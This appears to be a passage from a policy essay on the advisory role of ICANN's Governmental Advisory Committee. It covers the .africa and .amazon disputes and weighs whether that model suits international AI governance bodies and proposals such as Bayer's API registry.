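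The ruling only put DCA's application back into evaluation. BTW Media stresses that this evaluation was a separate decision on the merits, and DCA did not get .africa. The African Union Commission was still angry. According to Domain Incite, it called itself and ZACR victims of a "dysfunctional accountability process" and argued that the panel had not understood the role of governments. Its complaint has some force, because the delay affected an applicant that African governments supported and that had done nothing wrong.

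### Delay, vetoes and remedies

| Domain | Application | Board's refusal | Panel ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | March 2004 | March 2007 | February 2010 | Board approved it in March 2011 |
| .africa | March 2012 | June 2013 | July 2015 | DCA did not get it |
| .amazon | April 2012 | May 2014 | July 2017 | Amazon signed a contract in December 2019 |

An applicant gets nothing until ICANN adds its domain to the root zone, so delay benefits a government that wants to keep a name out. Delay also favours governments in some disputes over general policy. Governments have long wanted permanent protection for the acronyms of intergovernmental organisations. Advice on this from October 2014 was still open in August 2021, according to ICANN's *GAC Advice Status* (2021), but temporary protections remained in place, so the acronyms stayed protected while the governments waited.

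Atallah's testimony is strong evidence that the committee had something close to a veto in 2014, regardless of its formal powers under the bylaws. But that veto rested partly on the guidebook's "strong presumption", which applied to objections to new domains and not to advice in general. It also worked only as long as the governments stayed united and the applicant did not win a review.

An objection from any one government could prevent that unity. The United States objected in April 2013 but stayed neutral in Durban that July, which allowed consensus. Amazon had lobbied at least four governments, and none of them objected in Durban. Objecting strains a government's relations with the countries that care most about the name, which may be why two determined governments secured consensus with so little argument.

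These cases don't show how often the board follows advice, since they are famous because they went wrong. ICANN's register records the board's response to each item of advice, but an acceptance rate isn't easy to calculate from it, and the board sometimes accepts advice only in part. A simple count would also record .amazon as a success for governments, because the board formally accepted the Abu Dhabi advice before awarding the domain over the objections of the countries concerned.

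All three applicants won their reviews, but the panel did not award any of them a domain. A review could find that the board had made its decision badly and send the matter back to the same board. This was enough for Amazon and ICM, which faced few other obstacles once the board had to consider more than the governments' objections, but DCA still had to pass an evaluation.

In both the .amazon and .africa cases, ICANN lost largely because nobody had given an adequate reason for the objection. Since 2016, the bylaws have required a rationale for the committee's advice, which makes "creative ambiguity" harder to sustain and may make consensus harder to reach. But if governments agree on a reason and support it with evidence, their advice will be much harder for an applicant to overturn than the advice from Durban was.

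## How is the committee invoked in debates about AI bodies, and does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI governance sometimes cite ICANN but rarely mention its Governmental Advisory Committee. Most treat ICANN as an example of governments, companies, engineers and civil society making policy together, without discussing what governments in particular are allowed to do there. One exception is Sophia Bekele, whose organisation lost a bid for .africa after the committee objected to it.

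ICANN itself is a minor precedent in this field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists institutions that scholars have used as models for AI governance, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN, but not ICANN. It describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a frequent choice. A paper on the nuclear analogy would naturally emphasize the IAEA, but Charles Mok, a veteran of internet governance, writes that many people who work on AI have never heard of ICANN.

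Other texts refer to internet governance in general. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, drew three lessons from it: include many kinds of participants, involve the Global South early, and give civil society a voice. He named neither ICANN nor the committee. The Internet Governance Forum's *Applying Two Decades of Multistakeholder Governance to AI* (2025) outlines a workshop on lessons for the planned UN dialogue on AI, and also names neither. The multistakeholder idea clearly has supporters in AI policy, but they do not necessarily support confining governments to an advisory role.

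### The case for borrowing from ICANN

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) presents ICANN as a success of polycentric governance, in which several centres of decision-making overlap. Harré compares ICANN with principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage shared resources well, such as fisheries. He says that ICANN's groups have defined roles, the people affected by a policy help to write it, meetings are open, and sanctions range from community pressure to the removal of directors. He sees the 2016 transition as successful adaptation because the community kept its basic way of working and added new checks when the United States withdrew.

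Harré's case study is brief and leaves out the disputes in which arbitrators found that ICANN's board had broken its own rules. The match with Ostrom is also loose, since the sanctions she describes punish people who misuse a shared resource, while those he lists apply mainly to the board. He does not discuss the special status of governments' advice. His account supports the claim that ICANN has lasted and adapted, but it does little to show whether another body could copy the committee.

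Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who sat on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015, wants to keep the multistakeholder principle for AI but add more regulation. In *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, published in 2026 on the internet policy site CircleID, he argues that no group can manage AI alone and that letting one group dictate the rules could lead to exploitation and tyranny. He also argues that AI carries greater political risks than the internet and can act with far more autonomy, as when a weapon selects and kills a person. He thinks AI therefore needs many more rules than the domain name system, which engineers could run day to day without high risks.

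That concession matters for the comparison because binding rules usually come from legislatures and regulators, so governments would probably have to do more than advise. Kleinwächter does not say what powers they would have. His only institutional proposal is modest. He suggests that the UN's scientific panel on AI and the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, each appoint a liaison to the other. ICANN has a similar link. According to the Governmental Advisory Committee, its chair normally serves as a non-voting liaison to ICANN's board.

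Judit Bayer, a law scholar at Budapest Business School, has proposed a more detailed design. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) outlines a treaty organisation that would include companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. She developed the idea in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, which draws on the IAEA, the World Trade Organization and the engineers' association IEEE, and uses ICANN as its model for coordination through private contracts.

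In Bayer's organisation, states could veto foundational standards, which would give them more power than the committee, since it cannot veto any ICANN policy. They would have less power over individual cases. The committee can advise against a single application, as it did with .amazon, but Bayer's states would have no veto over technical enforcement, so they could not stop the organisation from cutting off a particular company.

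The proposal does not specify how many states a veto would require. If one were enough, the rule would resemble the committee's definition of consensus, but the result would be more serious because a single objector could leave the world without a standard.

### Mok and Bekele

The sharpest exchange about ICANN and AI took place on CircleID in March 2026. Chris McElroy had published *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, a list of 21 questions about what AI policy could learn from the internet's history. Mok replied with *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

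Mok answered that ICANN came out of unusually favourable conditions. The internet was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over control of key internet resources, and a community of engineers was ready to take on the work. Each domain name has to be unique, so the industry can charge for names, and ICANN's share of that money pays for its work and for wide participation. People also wanted a single internet, whereas most users and governments want a choice of AI systems. Mok still thinks AI governance lacks ICANN's bottom-up decision-making and its sharing of power with civil society.

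He serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee, which selects some of the directors, and used to chair its organisation for individual users in the Asia-Pacific region. These ties are a reason to be cautious about his view that internet governance largely works, but they make his refusal to recommend ICANN as a model more persuasive.

Bekele (2026), in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, accuses Mok of presenting ICANN as a potential model while ignoring people it had failed. She says ICANN advised the African Union to join the Governmental Advisory Committee and use it to oppose her application for .africa, an arrangement she calls "sovereignty subcontracted".

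Bekele has a stake in the dispute, and by her own account her allegations of misconduct by ICANN staff never went to trial. But part of her complaint doesn't depend on those allegations. The African Union Commission supported a rival applicant, so a party with a preferred candidate could use governments' advice against a competitor. The same could happen in an AI body if a government that hosts a large developer objected to a foreign rival on public policy grounds.

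Her alternative is less convincing on this point. She wants the Global South to help write the rules for AI, yet African governments had a recognised say over .africa through the committee, and they used it to oppose one African applicant in favour of another. The case is clearer evidence of a conflict between African governments and an African applicant than of Africa's exclusion.

She also argues that successful complainants often get no useful remedy. In one of her examples, a case over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and cost over $274,000 in panel fees. She writes that it ended in January 2026 because the company that brought it had ceased to exist in 2018, which nobody involved had noticed. An AI developer's product might be obsolete within a year, so even a much shorter review could come too late.

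Mok replied in the comments under his article on 7 March that Bekele had misread him. He said he had argued against using ICANN as a model, and that he agreed with much of what she wrote. He accepted that civil society's part in ICANN was imperfect and that a cynic might call it decorative. But he said ICANN, unlike AI governance, had at least included civil society from the beginning.

The two therefore agree that ICANN's mandate is too narrow for AI but differ over whether its way of sharing power is worth keeping. In May, Mok (2026) asked in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* whether there was room for "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics". He had in mind systems such as Taiwan's, where the state makes the rules and could give other groups a larger part in shaping them. That would reverse the roles at ICANN, with governments deciding and everyone else advising.

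### Four conditions behind ICANN's arrangement

Governments' advisory role at ICANN rests on four conditions:

- ICANN controls one shared resource that nearly everyone relies on.
- Its mandate is narrow.
- Its board can refuse what governments ask for.
- Governments are willing to advise rather than decide.

AI has no equivalent of the root zone. A developer does not need an entry in a central list for its model to work, and people can use many competing models at once. Bayer attributes ICANN's power to its control of the root zone, and proposes creating an artificial bottleneck to give an AI body similar power.

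The bottleneck would be a registry of application programming interfaces (APIs), the access points through which other software sends requests to a model. Providers of APIs for high-risk models would sign a contract with the organisation and accept its standards. A provider that broke the standards could lose its registration or access keys, or appear on a public list of offenders. Bayer prefers this to controls on data, code or computing power, which she considers too easy to create, steal or copy. She fears that tight limits on chips or training would drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol.

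Bayer admits several gaps. Developers could use unregistered APIs, clone registered ones or run models in closed systems. Powerful companies might capture the registry. Groups of connected narrow AI systems could do great harm, and a superintelligent system with no connection might act through people. She also concedes that nothing physical limits the number of APIs.

The main weakness is that customers would lose nothing by using an unregistered API unless a law or their cloud provider stopped them. The API would work for anyone who had its address, whereas a rival root zone fails for lack of users. The lack of a physical limit matters less, because nothing physical prevents a rival root zone either. In her July 2025 article, Bayer calls the registry a "legal bottleneck" and suggests leaving enforcement to member states. The organisation would then depend on the state coercion that her later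 proposal is meant to avoid.

Open models weaken the registry further. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among AI policy specialists. Some of them said that China had helped other countries build AI capacity more through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. A company can run such a model on its own machines without using anyone else's API.

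Bayer would add a top-level domain, .aiapi, for certified access points. The domain could work as a quality label, and she expects much of its effect to come from reputation. Losing an .aiapi name would be a weak sanction, because the provider could offer the same service under .com. The organisation would also have to obtain the domain through ICANN, where governments could object to it.

Computing hardware is a better candidate for a bottleneck. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. But this concentration gives leverage to two governments rather than to an independent body. ICANN could offer governments a role in running something it already controlled, while an AI body would first have to persuade those two governments to give it some control.

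Another objection is that ICANN's mandate is narrow. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reviews Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, which praises ICANN as a product of ordinary people working things out in meeting rooms. He grants in a footnote that ICANN may embody transparent decision-making, but only for an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes" over internet identifiers.

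Bayer tries to meet this condition by limiting her organisation to catastrophic risks and leaving out divisive subjects such as privacy and bias. Statements at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 suggest she is right that values divide governments. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law.

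However, even a narrow mandate can be hard to apply. Anyone can check whether a name is in the root zone, but experts may disagree when they forecast whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Even at ICANN, one name, .amazon, led to a long dispute over culture and sovereignty. A body that decided which AI systems were too dangerous to use would face harder arguments with far more at stake.

The board can refuse governments partly because of how its rules are designed, and an AI body could copy the 60% vote. Bayer doesn't copy it for foundational standards, over which states would have a veto, but her organisation could resist states on enforcement. The .amazon case suggests that voting rules are not enough, since the directors treated governments' advice as close to binding.

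Funding also affects independence. ICANN gets most of its money from fees connected with domain names, as Mok points out, so it does not need governments to fund it. An AI registry could charge fees too, but only if developers had to register. Otherwise it would probably rely on funding from governments or from the companies it was supposed to oversee.

Governments can also act directly against AI developers. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. If an AI body's board rejected the US government's advice, the government might impose the same policy anyway. This is true of ICANN to some extent, but the most advanced AI developers are concentrated in very few countries.

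### What governments do in AI bodies

The last condition is the furthest from being met. In the main international forums on AI, governments usually decide, appoint or host, and other groups advise or take part as guests.

| Body | Role of governments | Role of others |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, within the OECD | Member governments set its direction | Experts advise and contribute research |
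| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created it and approved its members | 40 experts write its reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The General Assembly created it, and two ambassadors chaired the 2026 session | Companies, researchers and civil society speak and send written comments |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Heads of state and government are members | Company executives and heads of UN agencies are members too |

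The scientific panel is the closest of these to ICANN in its independence, because governments do not write its findings. But it cannot make decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in their first report, saying this would politicise the evidence.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested pairing an expert committee with an advisory council of 40 member states. The UN later gave the 40 seats on the panel it created to individual experts instead.

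The Global Dialogue brought more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after preparations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At ICANN, a disagreement like this could lead to consensus advice, a board vote and negotiations. The Dialogue has no board to decide, so each side could simply state its priorities. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

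Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this kind of cooperation as multistakeholder but still "in the shadow of the state hierarchy". That fits the Dialogue well. Companies and civil society attended because governments had invited them.

The two governments with the most computing power disagree about global AI governance, and neither is offering to take an advisory role. On 3 February 2026, the United States voted against the resolution that appointed the UN panel. Later that month Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still sent an adviser from his office to the July Dialogue. China supports the UN process but is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have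 signed its founding agreement.

American distrust of intergovernmental bodies also shaped ICANN, but the United States offered other governments an advisory role in that private body, which it has not done for AI.

Some of the pressure for a stronger government role comes from the AI industry. In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. It was unclear whether the White House would welcome the idea.

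OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put forward a broader version in July. His forum would include independent technical experts as well as government representatives and act as a check on AI companies. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Altman modeled the forum on aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that critical decisions should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs".

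OpenAI has a commercial interest in this plan, since a US-led standard would probably suit American developers and spare them differing national rules. Even so, the company is asking governments to lead, whereas ICANN's arrangement assumed that private organisations could run the system and that governments needed a way to object. A committee that could only advise would not give governments the authority OpenAI's proposal calls for.
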